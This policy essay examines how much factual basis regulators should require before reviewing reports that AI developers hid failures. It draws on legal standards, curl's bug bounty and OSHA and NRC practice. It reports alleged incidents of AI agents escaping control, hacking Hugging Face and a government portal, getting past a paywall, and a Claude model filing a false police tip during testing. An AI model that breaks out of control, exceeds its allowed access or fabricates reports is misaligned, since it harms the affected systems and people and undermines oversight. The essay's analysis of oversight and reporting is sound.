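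OpenAI denies obstructing anyone. Pusateri said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes the comparison and points to an agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Both sides could be telling the truth about the briefings, since a company can brief an office repeatedly and still leave out what it most wants to know. Only the two sides know what OpenAI said in those meetings, so the public can't yet judge whether the company withheld anything it had to provide.

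Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported in late November what Bonta had told his newsletter readers about the case. Neither a court ruling nor a formal answer from OpenAI appears to have been public by then, so the state's account of the investigation remains one side of a lawsuit.

### What an outsider could have stated

People outside OpenAI had access to few of the facts in this dispute before the company or the press disclosed them. The table leaves out OpenAI's employees, some of whom presumably knew a good deal.

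| Fact or allegation | Status in late November 2026 | Who outside OpenAI could have stated it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Both companies say so | Hugging Face, from its own systems |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI says so | Probably nobody with confidence |
| An agent got into an Australian government health portal in June | The state alleges it, and the press reported it in September | The portal's operator, if it noticed |
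| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | The state alleges it | Probably nobody |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says OpenAI admitted it | Victims might have known about single cases, but nobody could have known the total |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape before July | The state alleges it | Owners of systems the agents misused might have seen the signs, but not OpenAI's response |
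| OpenAI withheld details from investigators | The state alleges it and OpenAI denies it | Nobody, because it would have happened during the investigation |

Outsiders could report effects on their own systems, but they knew much less about the pattern of failures or OpenAI's response to them, and concealment depends on that response. The table therefore supports the objection, since a report that gave a basis for alleging concealment would almost certainly have had to come from an employee.

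Once the press had reported an incident, outsiders could describe it in detail. The complaint that Platkin LLP filed for Public Citizen and other groups describes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These facts give an official plenty to check, but they come from news stories of September and October, so they wouldn't have exposed a failure that was still hidden.

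Hugging Face published its evidence before anyone had publicly identified the attacker, and OpenAI then came forward. California opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control only after the state had begun asking questions. If the state had needed to know about them before investigating, it might never have found out. However, the investigation began with a publicly confirmed attack on a named company, so it doesn't show that a bare accusation would have been enough.

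The state's complaint also offers a model for people who can't describe what a developer is hiding. It alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as the Associated Press reported. That allegation alone is close to a bare report, but the complaint also describes what the state demanded and what it says OpenAI sent back. An evaluator could similarly report that she asked for a set of transcripts on June 3, that the developer had promised her access to all of them, and that it sent only those from successful runs. An official could then investigate the request, the promise and the missing transcripts, even if the evaluator had no idea what those transcripts contained.

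Bonta's office is still seeking information of this kind, even though it has subpoena power. When it announced the lawsuit, it invited "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported, so it evidently expects to learn something from people outside the office.

### Information and belief

Courts let a plaintiff who suspects wrongdoing but can't see the defendant's records make allegations on "information and belief", a phrase for facts she has not seen herself. California's complaint uses it for every factual allegation, even for what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office directly, so the phrase doesn't show which facts the state witnessed and which it inferred.

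Florida's Attorney General took more care with this in June 2026, when the state sued OpenAI and Altman over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The *Complaint* (2026) makes its allegations on personal knowledge "as to all public statements made by the Defendants" and on information and belief about everything else. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children.

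Florida can prove what OpenAI said about its product by producing the advertisement or blog post, but it needs other evidence to prove that the statement was false or that OpenAI knew it was. The Midas Project's allegations have the same limit, since a reader can verify a public promise directly but has to infer what happened inside the company.

A form for AI reports could copy Florida's division, with one box for what the reporter saw or read herself and another for what she believes and why. The reasons matter because a general statement of "information and belief" doesn't explain where any particular belief came from. Florida's complaint, for instance, alleges without giving a source that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. An official who received the same claim in a report would want to know whether it came from a former manager or from a magazine.

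Other claims in the complaint are easier to trace to their sources. It supports its account of Altman's character with a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with more than a hundred people. It also quotes OpenAI executives' private writings from 2017 about making a profit, citing news reports on the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Florida could quote them because Musk's lawsuit had made them public. The public might learn more about the summer's escapes in the same way. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, could produce a fuller account in California's lawsuit, though Myrow added that this depends on the parties not settling before trial.

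### Fraud that the plaintiff cannot see

Accusations of fraud face a stricter standard in US federal courts. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a plaintiff to "state with particularity the circumstances constituting fraud or mistake". Judges usually take this to mean who did what, when, where and how. But the rule also says that a person's knowledge and intent may be alleged "generally", because a plaintiff can rarely see into a defendant's mind. (California and Florida sued in state courts, where this federal rule does not apply.)

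By this standard, an allegation of concealment would have to be exact about the escape and the misleading statement, but could be less exact about what the managers knew. Alleging knowledge "generally" still takes more than a bare assertion. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that even allegations about a defendant's state of mind need facts that make them plausible.

A lawsuit between two AI companies shows how hard it can be to allege that a company knew something. xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI *knowingly* obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. It was xAI's second attempt, and the judge did not allow a third. A customer or victim who accuses a developer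 of concealment would have to make much the same connection between what individuals did and what the company knew, with fewer resources than xAI had.

Many federal courts relax Rule 9(b) when only the defendant has the missing facts. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, explained in *Neubronner v. Milken* (1993) that a plaintiff may allege such matters on information and belief, but must still state the facts on which the belief rests. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of its own state's rules in *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertisements for sugary cereals. It accepted less detail from plaintiffs where the defendant must already have full information about the facts.

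The Ninth Circuit's exception is close to the stated-basis requirement. Plaintiffs do not have to know what is in the defendant's files, but they must explain the reasons for their suspicion. An engineer who has never seen her company's incident reports could meet this standard by describing her team leader's instruction to leave an escape out of the log, but a salesman who only feels that the company is hiding something could not.

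Courts have disagreed most sharply in False Claims Act cases about how much explanation is enough. This federal law lets private people sue on the government's behalf when someone has cheated it out of money, and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower often knows about the dishonest practice but has never seen the bill the company sent the government.

In *United States ex rel. Clausen v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2002), Jonathan Clausen, a competitor of the testing company LabCorp, accused it of performing unnecessary medical tests on residents of long-term care homes and charging the government for them. He described the alleged schemes at length but did not identify a single bill by its date or amount. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the dismissal of his case. The majority reasoned that the Act punishes false claims for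 payment, so a plaintiff can't describe a bad practice and then assume that bills must have followed. It accepted that an insider might learn about billing more easily but saw no reason to make an exception for an outsider.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was more lenient in *United States ex rel. Grubbs v. Kanneganti* (2009). James Grubbs, a psychiatrist who had recently joined a Texas hospital, said that two colleagues had told him over dinner how doctors there billed for visits that never took place. He said nurses then offered to help him record such visits. His complaint gave dates on which particular doctors had recorded false visits but included no bills.

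The court allowed his claims against the doctors to proceed. It held that details of a scheme could be enough if they came with reliable signs that someone had submitted false claims. The judges thought it would be strange for doctors to brief a new colleague on the fraud and keep recording imaginary visits if the hospital never billed for them.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears from these two cases. In 2005, the Eleventh Circuit let a nurse practitioner's case proceed even though she did not identify a specific bill, because she had learned from her employer's office administrator how the practice billed. The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to resolve the disagreement, including in October 2022, when it turned down three cases that raised it.

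In a concealed AI failure, the escape corresponds to the unnecessary test or imaginary visit, and the company's false or missing report to the government corresponds to the bill. If an office followed *Clausen* strictly, a reporter would have to say what the developer did or didn't file with the state. Hardly anyone outside the developer and the government could know this, because those filings aren't public. Under *Grubbs*, the engineer's account of the transcript and her team leader's instruction would probably be enough, since managers who order an engineer to leave an escape out of the internal log are unlikely to report it to the state. Hugging Face would not have enough to allege concealment under either approach, because it had seen only the attack.

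### Before discovery and before a first look

Even the more generous approach is designed for a decision with much larger consequences than opening a review. When a federal lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can normally begin full discovery. The defendant may have to search years of messages and send its executives to testify under oath. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), which introduced the plausibility requirement, the Supreme Court gave the cost of discovery as one reason to require more facts at the start. Otherwise, a company may settle a weak case because fighting it would cost more.

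In a first review, an official might read the developer's framework, compare it with the system card, look for an incident report in the state's files and send the company a few questions. Answering may take the developer some time, but its engineers don't have to testify and the public needn't know about the review.

A report too weak for a lawsuit can still deserve an official's attention because a first review costs much less than full discovery. Suppose uncovering a hidden failure is worth *B*, and an inquiry costs *c* and would uncover the failure with probability *r* if the allegation were true. The inquiry is worthwhile when the probability that the allegation is true exceeds *c*/(*rB*). If uncovering the failure is worth 100 units, and full discovery costs 20 units and always uncovers a real failure, the allegation needs more than a 20 percent chance of being true. If a first review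 costs 0.2 units and succeeds one time in ten, the allegation needs more than a 2 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that an office has more worthwhile reports than its staff can review.

An office can also correct an incomplete report more easily than a court can. When xAI failed for a second time to allege enough facts, the judge ended its case. An official can ask a reporter how she knows, wait for the answer, and reopen the matter if a second person writes in six months later. The official can also look for the missing fact, while a judge considering a motion to dismiss generally has to work with what the plaintiff has alleged.

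The False Claims Act separates the government's inquiry from the court's test. A whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so that the defendant doesn't see it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of substantially all the important evidence she has. The department must investigate diligently and has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. A judge normally considers Rule 9(b) only later, if the case continues and the defendant asks for its dismissal. By then the government has usually looked at the allegation, even if the complaint would fail under *Clausen*. An AI office that applied the court's test at intake, or before a first review, would reverse that order and lose the chance to find records that the reporter could not.

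## How many reports can be reviewed, and what false ones cost

A first review takes little enough work that an allegation is worth looking into even if it has only a small chance of being true. But an office may receive more such allegations than its staff can handle, and then reviewing one report means leaving another unopened. The argument for requiring reports to state their factual basis starts from this shortage of staff time. Hiring more reviewers would help, but AI companies want to hire the same specialists.

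Unfounded reviews also harm the accused. Even a confidential review takes time from the engineers who understand the logs, who would often otherwise be looking for real escapes. If word gets out, customers and investors will hear that the state suspects a cover-up long before they hear that it found none, which could be expensive for a company about to sell shares. According to the complaint by Platkin LLP, Anthropic filed an amended registration statement in November 2026. US companies submit this document before a public share sale.

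US banks report suspicious customers to the government in confidence, but the reports don't always stay confidential. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) briefly mentions a highly publicised case in which someone falsely reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

Supporters of a requirement also worry about abuse. If any message obliged an official to open a review, a rival could make a developer answer the state's questions just by sending an email. The rival wouldn't have to lie, since it could truthfully say that it was suspicious. Campaigners could do something similar in good faith. The groups that sued five AI companies in November say in their complaint that the defendants "must be stopped", and a group with that aim could sincerely report every new model and welcome the delay whatever the reviews found. A stated-basis rule would make both rivals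 and campaigners state facts that an official could check. But the danger arises only where review is compulsory, and Cal OES can already ignore a report from a rival that states only a suspicion.

### A thousand reports and 200 reviews

Whether a factual-basis requirement would help an overloaded office depends on how many true reports could meet it. The numbers in the following example are invented.

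Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 50 are true, and its staff can review 200. If they choose those 200 at random, they will find 10 concealed failures on average.

Now suppose the office adopts a hard bar and reviews only reports that include a stated basis. Ten percent of the 950 false reports can include one, so 95 pass. If 70 percent of the true reports can too, another 35 pass. The staff have time to review all 130 and find 35 concealed failures. But if developers have hidden their failures so well that only 15 percent of true reports can include a basis, an average of 7.5 true reports pass. The office then finds fewer failures than it would by choosing reports at random, and almost half its reviewing time goes unused.

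Let *N* be the number of reports, *T* the number that are true, *C* the number the office can review, and *s* the share of true reports that can state a basis. If the office reviews reports at random, it finds *T* × *C*/*N* failures. If it uses a hard bar and can review every report that passes, it finds *s* × *T*. The hard bar therefore finds more failures only if *s* is greater than *C*/*N*, which is 20 percent here. *T* cancels out, so the office doesn't need to know how many reports are true to apply this rule.

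A strict factual-basis requirement is therefore much more useful to an office that can review only a small fraction of its reports than to one that can review a large share. If staff can review 2 percent of reports, the requirement helps when more than 2 percent of true reports can meet it, but if they can review half, more than half of true reports must be able to meet it.

The office can avoid the worst result by reviewing reports with a stated basis first, then using its remaining reviews on a random selection of the others. In the 70 percent case, 70 reviews remain for the other 870 reports, of which 15 are true, so the office can expect to find 1.2 more failures. In the 15 percent case, 97.5 reviews remain for the other 897.5 reports, of which 42.5 are true, so it can expect to find 4.6 more.

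| How the office chooses | Failures found if 70% of true reports state a basis | False reports reviewed | Failures found if 15% do | False reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 190 | 10 | 190 |
| Hard bar | 35 | 95 | 7.5 | 95 |
| Stated basis first, the rest at random | about 36 | about 164 | about 12 | about 188 |

Reviewing stated-basis reports first finds the most failures in both cases, but a defender of the hard bar can object that it also means reviewing more false reports. In the 70 percent case, the office carries out about 58 extra reviews for each extra failure it finds, and nearly all of them burden a developer that hid nothing. In the 15 percent case, it carries out about 21. Whether 58 is too many depends on how intrusive a review is and how dangerous the hidden failures are.

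### What the example leaves out

The example favours random selection because it assumes that every review uncovers the truth. In practice, an official reviewing a report with no stated basis may not know which records to request. If reviews of true reports succeeded 80 percent of the time with a stated basis and 20 percent without one, random review in the 15 percent case would find about 2.9 failures, the hard bar 6, and the mixed method 6.9. The hard bar would outperform random review once about 6 percent of true reports could state a basis, down from 20 percent. The hard bar is therefore easier to defend than the first calculation suggests, although the mixed method still finds more failures.

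On the other hand, the example assumes that all failures are equally important. If developers hide their worst failures most carefully, the few that an office finds through bare reports could matter more than the many it finds through detailed ones.

The example also assumes that each true report concerns a different failure, that every review takes equally long, and that people's behaviour stays the same. But once an office announces a requirement, some honest people with thin evidence will stay silent, some will look for more evidence and risk exposing themselves, and liars will learn to add details. The last change matters most because it would raise the share of false reports that pass.

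### Two people and 12,000 tips

A few people can send a large share of the reports an agency receives. The *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips in that year and attributes about 12,000 of them to two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, or about 38 a day. If the SEC had reviewed 200 of the 2025 tips at random, about 89 would have come from these two.

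The SEC doesn't say whether their tips were false or whether the tips stated a basis. Requiring one might not have slowed these senders much, since anyone who sends 38 tips a day has either plenty of time or a way to produce them in bulk. An office could deal with such senders more directly by combining each person's tips into one file with one place in the queue. It would have to recognise the sender, which is harder if people can report anonymously through a new account each time.

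A broader count includes complaints from the public and referrals from other bodies. Mondaq's *New Sheriff New Stats* puts this count at a record 53,753, up almost 19 percent in a year, and reports 1,095 closed investigations. These figures suggest that full investigations are rare compared with tips. They don't give a success rate, because several tips can concern the same fraud and the SEC can open an investigation without a tip.

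The SEC also has an incentive problem that California lacks. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions of more than $1 million, while SB 53 offers no reward. The SEC can permanently exclude people who file three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it excluded five people in fiscal 2025. People are excluded for claiming money without a plausible connection to a case, not for sending weak tips.

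### What happened at curl

The SEC's figures don't show how many tips were right, but the developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, publish that information about the security reports they receive. In April 2019 they started a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. It drew 477 reports in its first five and a half years. According to *curl bug-bounty stats*, a post by the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, the developers confirmed 15 percent as security flaws and classed 19 percent as ordinary bugs. The other 65 percent described nothing that needed fixing.

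In 2025, the confirmation rate for reports to curl's bug bounty fell below 5 percent. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg blamed careless machine-written reports, or "AI slop", and worse reports from humans, some of whom he suspected had been misled by AI. In July 2025, he had estimated that slop made up about 20 percent of submissions, so most of the bad reports were not obviously machine-written.

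Three or four of the security team's seven members reviewed each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. At half an hour per person, finding one real flaw took the team 10 to 13 hours of work when 15 percent of reports were right, and 30 to 40 hours when 5 percent were. Some members could spare only three hours a week.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg thought the money was a large part of the problem, although other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise. He rejected charging a fee to submit a report, partly because it would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

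From March, the confirmation rate returned to about 15 or 16 percent, while the number of reports doubled again and nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance, according to a summary of Stenberg's (2026) post *High-Quality Chaos*. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were guessing, but AI tools were also getting better at finding flaws, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

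Accurate reports overwhelmed the team as well. By May more than one was arriving every day, most of them long and detailed, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his time on them. The project refused all security reports throughout July. Stenberg judged the break a success in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), though he couldn't yet say whether attackers had benefited. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, and the team confirmed it within hours. If she had found it in early July, her report would have had to wait about a month, because the project refused reports regardless of how serious they were.

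In October, the developers began asking people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders could help assess them, and kept the private channel for serious ones. Requiring reports to state their basis would have helped little by then, because almost all of them already did, so the developers had to sort by severity. An AI office that succeeded in getting detailed reports could face the same problem.

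### When a machine can write the basis

Before language models, the effort of writing a convincing false account kept the number of such accounts down. An incident in Philadelphia shows how little effort it now takes. On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the city's police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. According to an Anthropic report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, among other things, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

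The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the department learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, nine days after the company found it. The police have confirmed the submission from their own records, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026).

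This tip had a stated basis of sorts, since it gave a place and a period and presented its author as an eyewitness. An official who only checked that each element was present might have graded it as first-hand. But every fact in it was on the police's own page, which is the same problem as with the plaid shirt in *Florida v. J.L.*

The police did not explain why their system treated the message as spam. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news account of Anthropic's report. If the blank fields were the reason, the same filter would also discard messages from frightened witnesses who wanted to stay anonymous. A single tip that a model sent during a test doesn't show how often people will use models to send false reports on purpose.

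The earlier example shows what would happen if they did. There are still 1,000 reports, and 70 percent of the true ones still state a basis, but the share of false reports that can do so rises from 10 percent to 80. Now 795 reports pass, of which 35 are true. The office can review only 200 of them, and if it chooses them at random, it finds about 9 failures, one fewer than if it had ignored the stated basis. Reviewing those reports first, instead of rejecting the rest, gives the same result because they fill all 200 places. When more reports pass than the staff can review, a stated basis helps only if true reports are more likely to have one than false reports are.

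Detail can also make false reports slower to reject. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that the worst reports took only minutes to dismiss, while a long, well-presented one could take much longer to disprove. "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets," he wrote. A requirement that leads liars to replace one vague sentence with three pages of invented evidence could leave officials with more work.

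Asking people to declare their use of AI doesn't solve this. When curl's submission form asked, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banning AI use would also exclude good reports, since nearly all of curl's now involve AI. An engineer at an AI company might have a good reason to let a model rewrite her report, because her colleagues could recognise her style.

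Developers at curl can still separate true reports from false ones with a test that doesn't depend on how persuasive the reporter is. In a guide to writing good reports, reproduced alongside *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw when the developers run it. A machine can write a reproducer too, but the program can't trigger a flaw that doesn't exist, so it matters very little who or what wrote the report.

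Concealment can't be demonstrated with a test case, as a software bug can, and a model can fabricate a log as easily as a story. The closest substitute is a fact that the office can check against confidential information it holds. For instance, a reporter who describes a risk that appears in a developer's internal-use summary probably has inside knowledge. Follow-up questions also help, because a fabricator has to keep inventing details that may contradict each other or the records, although the fabricator can use a model to answer them.

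Even a report that passes a technical check can misinterpret the facts. In November 2026, Stenberg reviewed 45 findings about curl from an AI scanner. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) says that the developers accepted 41 as real defects, of which five were security flaws and 36 were ordinary bugs. An AI tool that searches developers' published documents or agents' traces could make a similar mistake by correctly identifying an escape but wrongly reporting that the developer covered it up.

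### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Reports can lose their value even if nobody lies. Takáts (2011) showed how in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a study of money laundering. Governments rely on banks to report suspicious transfers and punish those that don't. Takáts used a model to explain why harsher punishment can leave investigators knowing less.

In the model, a transfer is money laundering with probability α. A bank can pay to monitor the transfer for a warning sign, which appears with probability δ if the transfer is criminal and 1 − δ if it is legal, where δ is more than one half. The bank then decides whether to send a report. The government sees whether a report has arrived, but not how strong the bank's suspicion was, and chooses how much effort to put into investigating. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest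 customer.

When the bank reports only transfers with the warning sign, the probability that a reported transfer is criminal is αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)), where α is the probability that a transfer is criminal before any report and δ is the probability that the warning sign is correct. With invented values of 5 percent for α and 90 percent for δ, a reported transfer has about a 32 percent chance of being criminal, more than six times the chance before the report.

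But a transfer without the warning sign still has about a 0.6 percent chance of being criminal. The bank will report it anyway if a report costs less than the expected fine for not reporting, which is 0.6 percent times the chance that the government uncovers the crime times the size of the fine. If the fine is large enough, the bank reports every transfer. A report then leaves the probability that a transfer is criminal at 5 percent, where it started, so it is useless to the government.

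Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report, because every unnecessary report makes the others less informative and the bank that sends it doesn't bear the loss. He also finds that fines should be lower when the crime does more harm. The government already investigates more in those cases, which makes not reporting riskier for the bank, so adding a higher fine could lead it to report everything.

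As evidence, the working paper notes that US fines rose in the decade before 2006, especially after the Patriot Act, and that banks sent more reports while prosecutions fell. That pattern fits the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks reported more. Contrary to what the model might lead one to fear, the increase was not confined to poor reports. Closer supervision can evidently make banks search more carefully for suspicious transactions, as well as making them more nervous about failing to report them.

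The comparison with AI holds best for developers' reports about themselves. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident but not for reporting too much, and Cal OES must review whatever a developer sends. If companies reported every odd log entry to avoid penalties, they could use up time that officials might have spent on outsiders' reports, and a factual-basis requirement for outsiders would not prevent this. The 48-hour deadline in Newsom's plan would probably make this worse, since companies would have less time to rule out false alarms.

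Outsiders mostly face the opposite incentives from banks. Nobody fines an engineer for staying silent, and speaking up may end her career, so she is less likely than a bank to report a faint suspicion. Charging her a fee would punish someone who already bears most of the burden of reporting.

Takáts's model supports asking reporters to state their basis, because much of the harm comes from the bank's inability to say how suspicious it is. If the bank could mark some reports as weak, the government could put them aside. A report that separates what the reporter saw from what she heard from others gives an official similar information about its strength. This helps only if reporters are honest or the office can check their claims, and Takáts assumes that nobody can verify the bank's original suspicion afterwards. Every report also looked the same to the prosecutor in the laboratory experiment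 by Mechtenberg and colleagues.

### Punishing lies or raising the bar

A government could instead accept reports without requiring a factual basis and punish people who knowingly report falsehoods. The EU's whistleblower directive requires such penalties. Someone considering a false report to damage a competitor weighs the expected gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

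Such a penalty is weak because the chance of punishment is often close to zero. Investigators may be unable to trace an anonymous sender or reach one abroad, and they must show that the sender knew the report was false. A penalty also doesn't reduce honest mistakes, which could well make up most false reports about AI developers, and it may frighten truthful people who know that a company's lawyers will call them liars. Requiring a factual basis before accepting a report takes much less work, since the official needs only the report itself. But this requirement shuts out honest people who have no more facts to give, and liars can meet it by inventing some.

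A factual-basis requirement and a penalty for false reports can each make up for part of the other's weakness. It is almost impossible to prove that someone who wrote "I think they're hiding something" was lying. But if he wrote that he read a particular transcript on May 14, and the developer's access records show that he never opened it, investigators have evidence that his claim was false. Asking for a stated basis can make a penalty easier to enforce, even in an office that accepts reports with no stated basis.

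The office can also ask more of some reporters than of others. A rival company has no job to lose and can afford a lawyer, so the office could require it to file under its own name and have an executive sign a statement of the facts. This would address the fear of commercial abuse without asking more of the engineer. A rival could still ask an employee to report anonymously, but it would have to trust that employee to keep quiet.

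## What other regulators have learned

Under US workplace safety law since 1970, a worker who signs a complaint and states the grounds for it can oblige the government to send an inspector. An anonymous caller may get only a letter to the employer. The regulators of nuclear plants, cars and intelligence agencies have also had to decide how much a person must state before an official has to act. They have decades of experience with their rules, while the AI reporting channels in California and Brussels are about a year old.

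### Workplace safety: a signature and "reasonable particularity"

Section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets employees or their representative request an inspection if they believe that a violation threatens physical harm or that someone is in imminent danger. They must put the request in writing, sign it and give its grounds "with reasonable particularity". If the Secretary of Labor finds reasonable grounds to believe that the violation or danger exists, the government must inspect as soon as practicable. The Act doesn't require workers to explain how they know about the hazard, perhaps because they often work beside it.

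The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carries out these inspections. Its *Field Operations Manual* calls a complaint formal if it is in writing, is signed, and comes from a current employee or a representative. Most other complaints are non-formal, including those made by telephone and, at first, all those submitted through the website. A caller who works at the site normally has five working days to sign the complaint.

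OSHA staff also ask callers for the exact nature of the hazard and "the basis of the caller's knowledge". A questionnaire helps them get other details, such as where the hazard is, how many people are near it, and whether anyone has told the employer, when and how. Knowing whether the employer was told would help an official distinguish a hidden failure from one the company had missed. Because staff ask about this, callers don't have to know in advance that it matters.

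Officials normally inspect within five working days of a formal complaint about a serious hazard. If they see no reasonable grounds for an inspection, they must explain why in writing, and the worker can ask for a review.

When a complaint doesn't meet OSHA's criteria for an inspection, the agency opens an inquiry. An official tells the employer what the complaint alleges and asks it to investigate and reply within five working days, with photographs or measurements if it has them. The official then passes the reply to the person who complained. If she is a current employee and disputes the reply in a signed letter, her complaint becomes formal. If she has evidence that the reply is false, that is normally enough to justify an inspection. The employer therefore replies knowing that someone who works there may check what it says.

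OSHA will normally inspect after any credible allegation of a serious hazard, signed or not, and may also inspect because an employer has a bad record or ignored an inquiry. Signing a formal complaint mainly gives the worker procedural rights that an anonymous caller lacks. If she asks, OSHA must withhold her name from the employer. A lawyer, a relative, a member of the clergy or a nonprofit group can also sign for her.

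Under OSHA's regulation, the employer gets a copy of the complaint by the time the inspector arrives. Removing the complainant's name from that copy protects a warehouse worker who reports a blocked fire exit that 200 people walk past, but it would do little for an engineer whose complaint describes a message thread with five members.

OSHA has moved back and forth on how much to ask of people who complain. In 1974, a worker fired from a pesticide plant in Hopewell, Virginia, complained to the agency about a chemical called Kepone. Because he no longer worked there, OSHA handled his complaint as a retaliation matter and did not inspect. The following year, doctors found that Kepone had poisoned dozens of workers at the plant. OSHA then began inspecting after nearly every complaint and built up a backlog. In 1979, the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported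 that inspectors were spending much of their time on minor hazards, and OSHA went back to handling many less serious complaints by letter.

In the 1990s, an OSHA directive dropped the labels "formal" and "nonformal" and sorted complaints by other criteria. A later directive restored the distinction and clarified that classifying information as a complaint or a referral doesn't by itself determine whether OSHA sends an inspector.

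The Hopewell case shows the risk of basing rules on who is reporting. The man's complaint got a weaker response because of his employment status, although he knew the plant from the inside. An AI office that had to review only current employees' reports could give the same weaker response to an engineer who had resigned over a cover-up.

Even a legal duty to inspect depends on having inspectors. The Labor Department's inspector general found in 2021 that OSHA had received 15 percent more complaints in the first months of the pandemic than a year earlier but had carried out half as many inspections, even though section 8(f) hadn't changed.

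### Nuclear power: petitions and allegations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes safety concerns through two main channels, only one of which requires facts. Under the regulation 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may petition the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear licence or take other enforcement action. The NRC's staff handbook, *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019), requires petitioners to name the action requested and "set forth the facts that constitute the basis for the request".

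Staff first screen out general opposition to nuclear power, mass mailings and unsupported assertions. The handbook's example of an unsupported assertion is a claim that quality assurance at a plant is inadequate, with no further explanation. A review board then meets within three weeks and decides whether to accept the petition. It looks for "more than a bare assertion" and for facts "sufficient to warrant further inquiry". Under this wording, as under the research-misconduct rule, the amount of detail required depends on what the next official needs. The board also rejects issues that the agency has already resolved, unless the petitioner brings significant new information. If it accepts the petition, a senior official issues a decision with reasons.

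The process is public. The operator gets a copy of the petition, and the petitioner's name goes on the record. If someone wants to stay anonymous, staff offer another route, usually the allegation programme.

The NRC also sends any allegation of wrongdoing to its allegation programme, which does not require facts. For that programme, it defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". It defines wrongdoing as a violation committed deliberately or through careless disregard, which would normally include hiding a failure that the operator had to report. The NRC therefore generally moves a charge of concealment from the channel that requires facts to the allegation programme.

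| | Petition under 10 CFR 2.206 | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| What a person must supply | A written request for enforcement and the facts behind it | An assertion that something is improper or inadequate |
| The person's name | Public | Staff protect it as far as practicable |
| Volume | 38 petitions in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 | 261 allegations in 2024 |
| Outcome | No orders from those 38 petitions | From 2020 to 2024, staff substantiated about 22 percent of reactor concerns and 47 percent of materials concerns |

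The petition figures come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017), and the allegation figures from NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. The outcomes aren't directly comparable, because staff can substantiate a concern without ordering any action. Operators also reported 48 percent of the 2024 wrongdoing concerns, usually after looking into them internally. Still, accepting bare assertions has not filled the allegation program with worthless ones. Staff substantiate roughly one reactor concern in five, and the 2024 figure was 18 percent with some cases still open.

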